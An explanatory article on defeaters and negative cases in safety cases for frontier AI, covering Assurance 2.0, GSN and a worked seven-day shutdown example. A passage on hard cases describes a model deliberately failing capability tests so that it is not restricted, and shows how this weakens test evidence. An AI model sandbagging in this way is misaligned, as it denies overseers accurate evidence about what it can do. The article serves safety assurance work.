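# Negative cases and defeaters in safety arguments for frontier AI systems

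## Safety cases and why they need a negative side

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft for decades. Companies that build frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, began writing them in about 2024. A developer usually prepares the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model, then passes it to reviewers and then to the people who decide.

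Most of a safety case is a positive case, the argument that the system is safe. The negative case is the organised search for reasons that argument might fail, with a record of how each was investigated. Safety engineers call these reasons defeaters. Until someone investigates a defeater, it is only a doubt and may turn out to be groundless.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, name four components of a safety case: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies which system the case covers, who can use it, how they access it and which safeguards are running. A change of scope can invalidate an otherwise sound argument. For example, a developer can switch off a model it serves from its own computers, but not one it has released openly, since anyone may hold a copy. For this reason, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues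 (2024) suggest in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that a case for an open release may need more foresight.

The objectives define "safe enough". In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues count a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Goemans and colleagues don't set a number because, they argue, nobody can yet evaluate such thresholds reliably for frontier AI. Either way, the top-level claim is that the system meets the objective. The developer bears the burden of proof, and a reader should assume that the system is unsafe until they find the argument persuasive.

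The argument links the top-level claim to the evidence, normally in the form of a tree. The top-level claim is too broad to check directly, such as the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The subclaims below it get narrower at each level, until they are specific enough to assess using a test result, an expert review or a company document. Goemans and colleagues mainly use two methods to get from one level to the next. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as when a developer lists the ways a model could help a cyberattacker and argues that each is tolerable. Substitution replaces a claim with a closely related one that is easier to check, as when a developer argues that the model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities because it fails a set of vulnerability-finding exercises.

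Neither step works by itself. The list has to be complete, and the exercises have to resemble the real thing. A claim that states a condition of this kind is a side-claim. Write C for the parent claim, S₁ to Sₙ for its subclaims and W for the side-claim. Then the step has the form

(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ) implies C.

Without W, C can be false even if every test finds no problem. For example, a model may fail a set of exercises for reasons that have little to do with how much it could help a determined criminal.

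### Why AI developers took up the practice

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as a move from complying with rules to meeting goals. The regulator sets the goal, and the company chooses the means and shows that they are enough. The thinking was that the company is best placed to know how to make its own system safe, and that detailed rules lag behind fast-moving technology.

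Safety cases appealed to people working on frontier AI because the technology changes quickly and there are few rules to comply with. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out that car electronics and aircraft software have engineering standards that specify how much assurance each level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standards, so developers must work out for themselves how much assurance is enough.

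Anthropic and Google DeepMind both added safety cases to their safety frameworks, their company-wide policies for managing severe risks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). OpenAI, which came to safety cases later, called them "an aspirational north star" in September 2026 and said they were hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

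Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they are, and critics think they give false assurance. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that industries adopt it on face validity. In the familiar failure, a company produces the document because it has to and learns nothing from doing so. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted the danger.

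Feakins and colleagues worry that frontier AI developers could repeat this mistake. They object that developers have borrowed the term "safety case" but argue mostly about a finished model at the point of release. Aircraft safety, by contrast, depends on careful engineering decisions throughout development as well as on successful test flights.

### Four kinds of safety argument

The argument a developer has to make depends on what the system can do. An inability argument is that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm in question, even without safeguards. A safeguards argument is that the system has the capability, but protective measures keep people from using it for harm. A control argument is similar but concerns the system's own conduct, and holds that restrictions prevent damage the system could do if left alone. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the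 harm but will consistently behave well anyway. These terms are used loosely. Goemans and colleagues, for example, define control as inability given existing safeguards, which also covers protection against misuse.

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers relied largely on inability arguments, the simplest and best understood of these. An inability argument fails once the model becomes capable enough. The protections that OpenAI described in November 2026 rely instead on sandboxes (sealed computing environments), monitoring and evidence of aligned behaviour, which are used in control and trustworthiness arguments.

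### Assurance 2.0 and its three perspectives

The safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, one of the leading methods for judging whether a safety case deserves belief. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they want every reasoning step to be deductive where possible, so that the subclaims and the side-claim together guarantee the parent claim. Deductive steps, they write, ensure that "doubts have nowhere to hide". The case is still not a mathematical proof, because its premises are only plausible, but an explicit side-claim gives critics something definite to attack.

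An assessor then looks at the case from three perspectives. The positive perspective concerns the argument for safety: whether the evidence is weighty enough and the reasoning valid. From the negative perspective, the assessor looks for defeaters and tries to resolve them. The residual perspective covers the defeaters that remain unresolved, which, as *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) puts it, someone must accept before the case is complete. (A later two-page summary, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, has four perspectives, because it counts logical and probabilistic assessment separately and calls the search for defeaters "dialectical".)

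A finished case must be indefeasible, which means its authors must be sure that they have attended to every doubt they identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby do not require certainty, because some doubts will always remain. A case can still be indefeasible as long as people know about these doubts, have examined them and have made a conscious decision about them.

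A safety case may contain no doubts because there were none worth recording or because nobody looked for them. The text can be the same either way, so readers need a record of the search to tell the difference. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the search for defeaters to be as systematic and well documented as the search for hazards already is in safety engineering.

### The argument for seeking doubts on purpose

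Indefeasibility gives one reason for a negative case. Another reason concerns the people who write the positive one. Barrett and colleagues set it out most fully, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers write the safety cases for their own systems.
2. They want these cases to reach a particular conclusion, namely that the system is safe enough.
3. People who reason towards a conclusion that they want tend to look for evidence in its favour, and to read ambiguous evidence that way.
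4. So the positive case alone is an unreliable guide, and somebody has to look for doubts on purpose.

Premise 1 accurately describes the practice, which is deliberate. Goal-based regulation requires the developer to make the safety case because the developer has the knowledge. An outside body could write the case instead, but it would have to get most of its information from the developer.

Premise 2 needs more care. Psychologists distinguish accuracy-oriented reasoning, which aims at the right answer, from goal-oriented reasoning, which aims at a particular answer. Barrett and colleagues raise the concern that developers' reasoning will be goal-oriented, but they do not demonstrate it. Developers also have reasons to want accuracy, since a release that goes badly wrong will hurt the company too. However, Goemans and colleagues list two pressures in the other direction as defeaters in their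 own template: commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks on which the model performs poorly, and developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down or withdraw it from the market.

Premise 3 can cause harm even when everyone is honest. Confirmation bias is the tendency to search for and interpret information in ways that fit what one already believes. Suppose a team expects its model to be harmless and chooses tests that happen to be a poor match for the model's real strengths. The model fails them, and the team records the failure as evidence of inability. Every number in the report is correct, but bias affected the team's choice of what to measure. Barrett and colleagues expect overconfidence, anchoring on early results and groupthink to matter too. They rely on general psychology rather than a study of how far such biases have distorted actual AI safety cases. This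 is enough to justify suspicion, but not to determine how large a correction to make.

If a safety case's authors lean one way, readers should discount what they write. Adding a negative case would not necessarily fix this, because the same authors could write a half-hearted one. Barrett and colleagues propose that developers argue for safety as strongly as they can while other people, inside and outside the company, attack the argument. The two sets of biases then cancel out, or at least correct each other substantially, much as defence and prosecution do in court.

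The analogy with a court is imperfect because a court also has a judge who belongs to neither side. A company that decides on its own releases employs the people who argue that a system is safe, may well choose the people who argue that it isn't, and makes the final decision. The value of a negative case will therefore depend a good deal on who conducts it and what they are allowed to see.

Some critics would rather drop safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. He may be right about the effects, but a team that wants a particular answer can be selective in collecting evidence as well as in arguing, and a bare collection of evidence has no side-claims for a critic to dispute. Even a perfectly impartial team would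 still need to search for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI will be so complex that, however carefully they are thought through, doubts will remain about whether their authors have considered everything relevant.

### An example: seven days to take a model offline

The top-level claim in Goemans and colleagues' template for a cyber inability case is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Developers can list the main conventional attacks and test whether the model helps with them. They cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the template relies on a plan to watch for them after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if the case no longer holds. Strictly speaking, this branch is not an inability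 argument, because it allows that the model might prove capable and depends on the developer reacting in time.

Barrett and colleagues expanded the branch and added hypothetical figures. In their version, the developer needs at most 7 days to detect a novel type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. Three subclaims support this claim, and two of them have a defeater.

| Stage | Subclaim | Time allowed | Defeater |
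|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks | 1 day | D1: novel attacks have gone undetected for many weeks |
| Revision | The developer updates the safety case after detection | 5 days | None in the example |
| Shutdown | The developer takes the model offline once the top-level claim has become false | 1 day | D2: decision-makers under pressure have not followed shutdown protocols |

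The step also needs a side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay. They take 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 days, so the plan has no slack. If the report of an attack waits one day before anyone begins the revision, the total is 8 days and the claim is false.

D1 concerns the evidence that monitoring works. The attacks in question did not involve AI, but they were new at the time, and defenders missed them. If detection took three weeks, the total would be 21 + 5 + 1 = 27 days, even if the other two stages went well. Barrett and colleagues think D1 is quite likely to be true, because attackers work hard to stay hidden and sometimes exploit vulnerabilities for long periods without being noticed.

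D2 applies to a different part of the argument. The developer's evidence for a one-day shutdown is a successful test of its emergency protocol, and this evidence counts only if the test represents real conditions. In a drill, nobody has to give up the revenue from a popular product, so D2 challenges the side-claim that the drill is representative, but not the test result. Like the figures, D2 is an assumption made for illustration and does not refer to any particular company.

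The 7-day limit matters because a neighbouring branch of the argument claims that a novel AI-enabled attack would not do more than $1 billion of harm in that time. The evidence is that no earlier novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the 7 days from its detection. Barrett and colleagues note one possible defeater, that the argument counts only monetary harm. Another is that the historical losses are counted from detection, whereas the 7-day limit also includes the time before detection. If D1 is true, an attack could do weeks of damage that the $1 billion comparison leaves out. Someone trying to break the case would be more likely to notice this mismatch than a team trying to complete it.

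## What counts as a defeater

*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) borrows its definition of a defeater from the theory of knowledge. A defeater is a claim that would leave our original belief unjustified if we came to believe it. The claim can be true or false, and people can investigate which it is. Accepting a defeater removes the justification for the original belief, but that belief may still be true.

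A defeater can undermine the argument for a belief even when the belief is true. In Bertrand Russell's example of the stopped clock, Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater for her belief, even though both are true. Similarly, a model may be harmless even though the case for its safety rests on a broken test. A critic who establishes a defeater has shown that the developer's argument does not justify its conclusion, but may have shown nothing about the model.

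### Attacking claims, evidence and inferences

The idea of a defeater comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who wrote about it from 1967 onwards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recount in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the grounds do not support the conclusion, whether or not it is true. Pollock wanted rules for what an ideal reasoner should conclude while defeaters are unresolved. Bloomfield and Rushby see little need for such rules, because they expect developers to resolve the defeaters before anyone draws a conclusion.

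Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University adapted the idea for safety arguments. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein use a third kind, the undermining defeater, which attacks the evidence. They hold that there are only three kinds. An argument consists of claims, evidence and the inferences that connect them, so a critic has nothing else to attack. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) applies the same three categories to safety arguments that include mathematical proofs.

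The table sets out three short arguments with a defeater of each kind. The first two, from Goodenough and colleagues, are that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, and that the key markings on a medical device are unambiguous because an expert review found no ambiguities. The third, a hypothetical one for frontier AI, is that a model cannot find serious vulnerabilities in real software because it failed a set of vulnerability-finding exercises.

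| Kind | Target | Tweety | Keypad | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Claim | Tweety is a penguin | Users have made errors because they misread the markings | A researcher has used the model to find a serious flaw in a popular browser |
| Undermining | Evidence | Tweety is a bat | The experts reviewed an earlier design | The testers ran the exercises on an earlier version of the model |
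| Undercutting | Inference | Tweety is too young to fly | The review process was deficient | The testers gave the model less time and fewer tools than an attacker would |

Each kind of defeater needs a different response. If the testers used the wrong version of the model, they can repeat the exercises on the right one. If they gave the model too little time, repeating the same exercises won't help, and they need better ones. If the researcher really found the browser flaw, no further exercise can make the claim true.

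An undercutting defeater usually contradicts a side-claim, which the developer may not have written down. D2, the worry that managers under pressure would not follow a shutdown protocol that worked in a drill, is an example. D1 is harder to classify. The claim is that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, and D1 is the objection that some novel attacks went undetected for many weeks. If the defenders who missed those attacks used the same monitoring as the developer, D1 is a counter-example to the claim. If they used worse monitoring, D1 is only a reason to ask whether the developer's evidence is good enough.

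This ambiguity is common at the start of an investigation. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine someone who doubts whether a mathematical check of some software handles simultaneous processes correctly. The fault might lie in the claim, the evidence, the argument or the software itself, and nobody can tell which without investigating. The labels are not entirely stable either. In their 2020 manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby describe inadequate evidence as undercutting. It is more important to say what is wrong than to choose the right label.

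### Exploratory and exact defeaters

Defeaters can also be classified by their logical relation to the claim they attack. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, call a defeater exact if it negates the claim it attacks, and exploratory otherwise. Suppose the claim is that the model cannot find serious vulnerabilities. The exact defeater is that the model can find them, and the claim is false exactly when this defeater is true. "The testers gave the model too little time" is an exploratory defeater. If it is true, the claim is unsupported but may still be true.

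Exact defeaters differ from rebutting ones in what a refutation achieves. Refuting the exact defeater, not-A, establishes A, which refuting a rebutting defeater may not do. Suppose a critic says that the model found a flaw in a particular browser. If the critic is right, A is false, so the defeater is a rebutting one. If the developer shows that the critic is wrong, the developer has answered one objection, but A could still be false because the model might have found a flaw in some other program.

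### Arguing for safety by refuting danger

Eliminative argumentation makes a whole safety case out of exact defeaters. It descends from Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that a scientist could establish a theory by refuting all the reasons why it might be false. Applied to a safety case, the method goes like this:

1. Start from the claim that the system is safe.
2. Attach the exact defeater U, that the system is unsafe.
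3. List the reasons R₁ to Rₙ why it might be unsafe.
4. Refute each of them.
5. Conclude that the system is not unsafe, and therefore that it is safe.

The move from "not unsafe" to "safe" is harmless in ordinary logic. The trouble comes earlier, between refuting the reasons and rejecting U. Suppose that any reason on the list would be enough to make the system unsafe:

(R₁ or … or Rₙ) implies U.

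Refuting every R then tells us nothing about U. To think otherwise is to commit the fallacy that logicians call denying the antecedent. A flat battery will stop a car, but a charged battery doesn't guarantee that the car will start. What the argument needs is the converse:

U implies (R₁ or … or Rₙ).

This says that if the system is unsafe, it is unsafe for a reason on the list. In other words, the list is complete.

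Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the danger with a newly installed light. An electrician argues that the light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK. A critic replies that each might work now but fail soon. The electrician's list was complete if "OK" meant working now but incomplete if it meant likely to keep working, and nobody noticed the ambiguity until the critic objected.

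An ordinary positive argument has the same problem. The second formula is logically equivalent to

(not R₁ and … and not Rₙ) implies not U,

which is the step a developer takes when they split safety into parts and argue for each. Eliminative argumentation therefore doesn't get a developer out of having to show that the list is complete. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge this openly by adding an undercutting defeater to their keypad argument, that the engineers have not identified every relevant design error. In frontier AI, the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues runs into the same difficulty with novel attacks, which nobody can list in advance.

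The argument for the eliminative form is psychological. BlackBerry QNX, which makes safety-critical software, reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* that it asks the engineer preparing a case to argue that the system is unsafe and to record every doubt. An engineer who looks for evidence to confirm that claim will then be looking for faults. This is the company's account of its own method, but the mechanism is plausible, and the eliminative form doesn't weaken the logic. Bloomfield and Rushby still prefer positive arguments for most purposes and use eliminative ones where they help.

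### Hazards, risks and other neighbours

Rushby compares a defeater for an argument to a hazard for a system. Both are conjectures about what might go wrong, one in the argument and the other in the system. Suppose users can switch off the filter that blocks requests for malicious software. That is a hazard because it could lead to harm. It is also a defeater if the safety case relies on the filter. But a report on tests of the wrong model gives rise to a defeater even if the right model is harmless. A hazard that the developer has described and shown to be under control is not a defeater.

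Writers distinguish defeaters from hazards in slightly different ways. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, gives the presence of a hazard as an example of a rebutting defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a defeater is more properly called a hazard if it requires changing the system as well as the argument. The disagreement mostly disappears once we separate a weakness in a filter, for example, from the claim that the weakness exists.

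A defeater is true or false, whereas a risk is a quantity, the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Someone may still estimate how much harm would follow if a defeater were true. Uncertainty becomes a defeater when someone says what might be wrong and where in the argument. If a developer claims only that a model solves between 2% and 9% of some exercises, uncertainty about the exact rate is not an objection.

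A counter-example is an instance in which a claim fails. It supports a rebutting defeater, but a critic can undermine or undercut an argument without one. A counter-case is larger than a defeater because it is a whole structured argument for the opposite of a claim. "The model can find serious vulnerabilities" is an exact defeater, and a critic who backs it with evidence and reasoning has begun a counter-case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing a counter-case when reviewers are still not persuaded by somebody else's argument, or when developers are struggling to support a claim and might learn something by arguing the opposite.

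### Hard cases

A reviewer may feel that something is wrong with a step but be unable to say what. Bloomfield and colleagues let the reviewer attach that thought to the step. It fits Rushby's definition of a defeater, since anyone who believed the step was wrong would no longer be justified in relying on it, but it is nearly useless until someone makes it more specific. Goodenough and colleagues set a helpful standard by saying how to recognise each design error on their list. A vague unease should count as a doubt and be investigated, but a reviewer who can never say what would confirm it has given the developer nothing to answer.

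Objections to scope are harder to classify. Suppose a developer argues that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and a critic objects that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. The critic has given no reason to doubt the claim as written, so on a strict reading this is not a defeater. But managers will use the claim to decide whether to release the model, and Bloomfield and Rushby define indefeasibility in terms of doubts that could change the decision. The best solution is to write down the missing step. If the safety case says that the model is safe to release because its cyber risk is acceptable, the critic's objection undercuts that inference. Assurance 2.0 has a step called concretion for replacing a vague claim with a precise one. In the example of the light, the real mistake was to turn "OK" into "OK now" without saying so. Barrett and colleagues raise an objection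 to scope against their own example when they complain that it counts only monetary harm.

Other doubts are clear, but no available evidence can settle them. For example, someone may discover next year how to get much more out of a model than today's testers can. This doubt counts as a defeater because it gives a definite reason to distrust a claim about what the model can do, and the definition doesn't require that we be able to settle it. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a close parallel in computer security, where advances elsewhere might make an encryption key too short. They treat that doubt as a valid defeater that the developer must acknowledge and assess. If the developer accepts it, it becomes a residual doubt.

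The hardest example is the suspicion that a model underperformed on purpose. A model that could tell it was being tested might fail deliberately, perhaps because success would lead its developer to restrict it. The test scores would be accurate, since the model did fail, but they would not justify the inference from "it failed" to "it cannot succeed". The defeater is therefore undercutting, and it applies to every capability test because they all rely on that inference.

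A small calculation shows how much damage this can do. One measure of the strength of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss compares how likely the evidence is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Let the claim be that a model lacks some dangerous capability, and suppose that:

- a model without the capability fails every test;
- a model with the capability that tries its best fails any one test 10% of the time, independently of the others.

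A capable model then fails three tests with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so three failures are 1,000 times likelier if the claim is true. Now add a 5% chance that a capable model would fail every test on purpose. The probability that a capable model fails all three becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

and the ratio falls from 1,000 to just under 20. More tests hardly help, because the ratio can never exceed 1/0.05 = 20. The numbers are invented, but the ceiling is there for any fixed chance of deliberate failure.

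This defeater applies to a side-claim that all the tests share, that the model was trying to perform well, so it is more serious than a minor objection to each test. The developer cannot refute it by running more tests of the same kind and needs evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation.

### Indefeasible confidence

If defeaters can be this wide-ranging, a developer needs a way to decide when to stop looking for them. Rushby uses the indefeasibility criterion, which comes from a long dispute about knowledge. Philosophers had traditionally taken knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose beliefs were justified and true but did not seem to count as knowledge, as with Alice and her stopped clock. One popular repair is to also require that the justification be indefeasible, meaning that it has no defeaters.

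Requiring that a belief have no defeaters is too strict. Suppose we see someone who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a library book, and conclude that Tom stole it. Unknown to us, Tom's mother says that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library. Her statement is a defeater for our belief, but she has dementia, there is no twin, and Tom did steal the book. So the requirement has to be that every defeater is itself defeated. This could lead to a regress, because whatever defeats the defeater might have a defeater too.

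Rushby leaves that puzzle to the philosophers. He aims for well-justified belief, which he thinks is the best people can achieve. He calls a case indefeasible when no new information would make us withdraw our belief in it, or, more realistically, when we cannot imagine any such information.

The obvious objection is that nobody can rule out all future information. Rushby replies that the demand is valuable because its severity makes developers argue that they have thought of everything. This reply is not enough by itself, because a developer who has to declare that an impossible standard has been met will be declaring something false, although the standard may well encourage hard work.

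Bloomfield and Rushby give a better reply by considering only credible doubts that could change the decision. Someone can always suggest that every computer in the laboratory is misreporting its results, but reviewers don't have to take the suggestion seriously without some reason to believe it. The restriction also answers the worry that the criterion invites endless nuisance objections. Rushby points out that a nearly finished case will already contain answers to most of them, so reviewers can dismiss them quickly. That is a fair point, but it doesn't reduce the work needed to get the case nearly finished.

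Bloomfield and Rushby do not always keep to the modest version, however, since they also write that indefeasibility is lost "when there may be doubts that we do not know about". Read literally, this means no safety case could be indefeasible, because there may always be such doubts. On the most charitable reading, indefeasibility depends on how well people searched for defeaters. They say that engineers judge a hazard analysis by the track record of its method and the diligence of the people who applied it, and they want similar standards for the search for defeaters.

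That works tolerably well for aircraft, where the methods have a long record. Frontier AI has no comparable record, and its systems have less design to search for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to work out after the fact why a machine-learning system is safe, because such systems lack the structure and design that could provide reasons. Teams that are poor at thinking of possible defeaters will also pass the "cannot imagine" test most easily.

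Goodenough and colleagues ask for less. They accept that doubts can go on forever, and that developers stop when they judge that no further doubt is credible. The developers then publish the doubts they found and what became of them, and anyone may reopen the case later. In practice, developers stop at the same point as under Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, but they make a weaker declaration, which is easier to defend for frontier AI. The two positions may be close. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, keep indefeasible confidence as their goal, while Bloomfield and colleagues concede that even an indefeasible argument may leave us less than totally confident, since it may rest on a hazard analysis that nobody can declare perfect.

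Whether a doubt counts as a defeater then depends on who decides if it is credible, and when. A reviewer could reasonably dismiss the possibility that a model underperformed deliberately if the model is too weak to recognise a test. The same dismissal would be unreasonable for a much more capable successor, even if its scores and the developer's argument were identical.

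## How a defeater is recorded and what it does to the case

A doubt that reviewers can dismiss for one model may be serious for the next, so they need a record of earlier doubts and the answers to them. Assurance 2.0 keeps this record inside the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a software tool, Clarissa/ASCE, that displays a safety case as a diagram in which each claim, item of evidence and reasoning step is a node. Claims are blue ovals, and a defeater is a red oval with an arrow to the node it attacks.

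A defeater's arrow can point to any node, including another defeater. A reviewer can first attach a vague remark to the step that looks wrong. Someone must later dismiss the remark or sharpen it into a definite claim, such as "the justification for this step is inadequate", and investigate that claim. The investigation goes underneath the defeater as a subcase, a small argument with its own claims and evidence about whether the defeater is true. If a defeater has no subcase, nobody has investigated it yet.

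The tool treats every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues considered giving reviewers a box to tick for each step they approved, but preferred defeaters because a missing tick doesn't show what is wrong. The drawback is that a step nobody has read looks the same as one that ten reviewers have accepted.

### Defeaters that attack other defeaters

Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of a newly installed light to show how a reply works. The critic uses a defeater to attack the electrician's side-claim that only the bulb, the switch and the wiring need checking. The defeater's subcase gives three possibilities: the bulb works now but will soon fail, or the switch will, or the wiring will. These are joined by "or" because the critic needs only one to be true.

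The electrician replies with a second defeater, against the possibility about the bulb. He claims that the bulb has a long life, and his evidence is that it is an LED. This reply succeeds, so the possibility about the bulb is false. But nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the critic's defeater is still open and the electrician can't claim that the light is OK.

A reply has to introduce something new. If the critic says a claim is false and the developer attaches a second defeater saying only that it isn't false, the two cancel out and nobody has learned anything. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend that a reply usually dispute a particular claim in the critic's subcase, as the electrician's does.

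### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is another established way to draw safety cases. It calls claims "goals" and references to evidence "solutions". Its optional dialectic extension adds a way to record objections, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses to represent defeaters. *OntoGSN* (2025) defines a defeater in this extension as any goal or solution that challenges another element of the argument. The table compares the two systems, mostly following Bloomfield and colleagues.

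| | Assurance 2.0 | GSN with the dialectic extension |
|---|---|---|
| How a doubt appears | A special kind of node | An ordinary goal or solution with a special arrow |
| What it can attack | Any node | Any node, or a link between nodes |
| Possible verdicts on a claim | True, false or unsupported | True or false, with a large X for false |
| Effect on claims further up | Fixed rules | Expert judgement |
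| Settled doubts in the finished case | Developers can keep them as commentary | Developers choose whether and how to show them |

GSN and Assurance 2.0 differ only slightly in what critics can challenge. GSN represents an inference as a link between two goals, so critics need to be able to challenge links. Assurance 2.0 has separate nodes for inferences, which critics can challenge.

Reviewers need a third verdict besides accepting a claim or rejecting it. Suppose a reviewer discovers that the testers ran their exercises on an earlier version of the model. The claim that the current model is harmless might still be true, so the reviewer shouldn't reject it, but nobody should rely on it, so the reviewer shouldn't accept it either.

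Under the GSN standard, a defeater's effect on the rest of the argument is "a matter for expert judgement", and engineers are expected to redesign the argument at that point anyway. That may be good enough for a small case and a disinterested team. In frontier AI, the experts may work for the company that wants to release the model, and informal judgement lets them decide how much of the argument the defeater undermines. Bloomfield and colleagues have an interest in preferring their own system, but its fixed rules do have an advantage here.

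### The rules for true, false and unsupported

Under the rules of Bloomfield and colleagues, the assessment begins at the bottom of the argument and moves up one step at a time.

| Part of the argument | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Assumption that the developer has labelled and justified | True |
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| Claim about what a test measured | True if the evidence is there, otherwise unsupported |
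| Claim about what the measurement means | True if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim that needs all of its subclaims | True if the side-claim and every subclaim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim that needs any one of its subclaims | True if the side-claim and at least one subclaim are true, otherwise unsupported |
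| Claim attacked by an exploratory defeater | No change if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim attacked by an exact defeater | The opposite of the defeater's verdict, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |
| Defeater accepted as a residual doubt | False |

An exploratory defeater that points to evidence or a reasoning step affects the claim directly above that evidence or step. In 2024 Clarissa/ASCE did not yet support reasoning with false claims, although Bloomfield and colleagues thought the rules would be easy to implement.

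An exploratory defeater has the same effect on a claim whether it is true or merely uninvestigated, so the reader has to look at the defeater itself to find out which. A true defeater requires a change to the argument and perhaps to the system, whereas an uninvestigated one first needs to be investigated.

The rules also treat every defeater as relevant. People have to judge whether a doubt bears on the node it attacks, and the tool doesn't check their judgement. So one line in a red oval is enough to make the top-level claim unsupported, even if the doubt is silly. This makes doubts easy to raise, which is useful when developers are inclined to overlook them, but somebody has to dismiss the bad ones.

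### Why a false subclaim leaves its parent unsupported

A step in a safety case means only that the parent claim is true if the side-claim and all the subclaims are true. Concluding that the parent is false because one of these supporting claims is false would be denying the antecedent, as in the car battery example.

The seven-day example allows 1 day for detection, 5 for revising the safety case and 1 for shutdown. Suppose detection takes 2 days, so the first subclaim is false. If the revision takes 3 days, the total is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 days and the parent claim is true. If the revision takes the full 5 days, the total is 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 days and the parent claim is false. The failure of the first subclaim therefore doesn't show whether the parent claim is true or false, and the correct verdict on the parent claim is "unsupported".

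There is one exception: a false subclaim makes the parent claim false if the parent can be true only when all its subclaims are. Clarissa/ASCE can't detect these cases because it doesn't interpret the wording of claims, so Bloomfield and colleagues tell developers to use an exact defeater for them.

The same caution applies to arguments against safety. Suppose the electrician shows that the bulb, the switch and the wiring will all last for years. The critic's defeater is now unsupported, but it could still be true, because the light might soon fail for some other reason. An unsupported defeater still counts against the claim it attacks, so the electrician has to refute the defeater itself.

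Bloomfield and colleagues are less strict in their introduction, where they write that a defeater is refuted once a second defeater against it has a good subcase. Their detailed rules also require the second defeater to be exact, which is better. Suppose a critic says that the testers gave the model too little time, and cites a memo. The developer shows that the memo is about a different model. The critic's claim has lost its evidence, but it may still be true. To refute it, the developer needs to show that the testers gave the model enough time.

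A verdict of "unsupported" should have the same effect on a release decision as "false", even though it may sound mild, because it means the developer has not met the burden of proof.

### Four outcomes for one defeater

Barrett and colleagues attach D1, the objection that novel attacks have gone undetected for many weeks, to the evidence for one-day detection, so it first affects the detection claim. That claim supports the seven-day claim, which supports the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, which supports the top-level claim. The table applies when the developer has already settled D2, the worry about managers under pressure, and every other doubt. Otherwise the top-level claim would be unsupported whatever happened to D1.

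| What happens to D1 | Verdict on D1 | Detection within 1 day | Offline within 7 days | No unacceptable cyber risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody investigates it | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The developer refutes it | False | True | True | True |
| An investigation sustains it | True | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The developer accepts it as a residual doubt | False, by convention | True | True | True |

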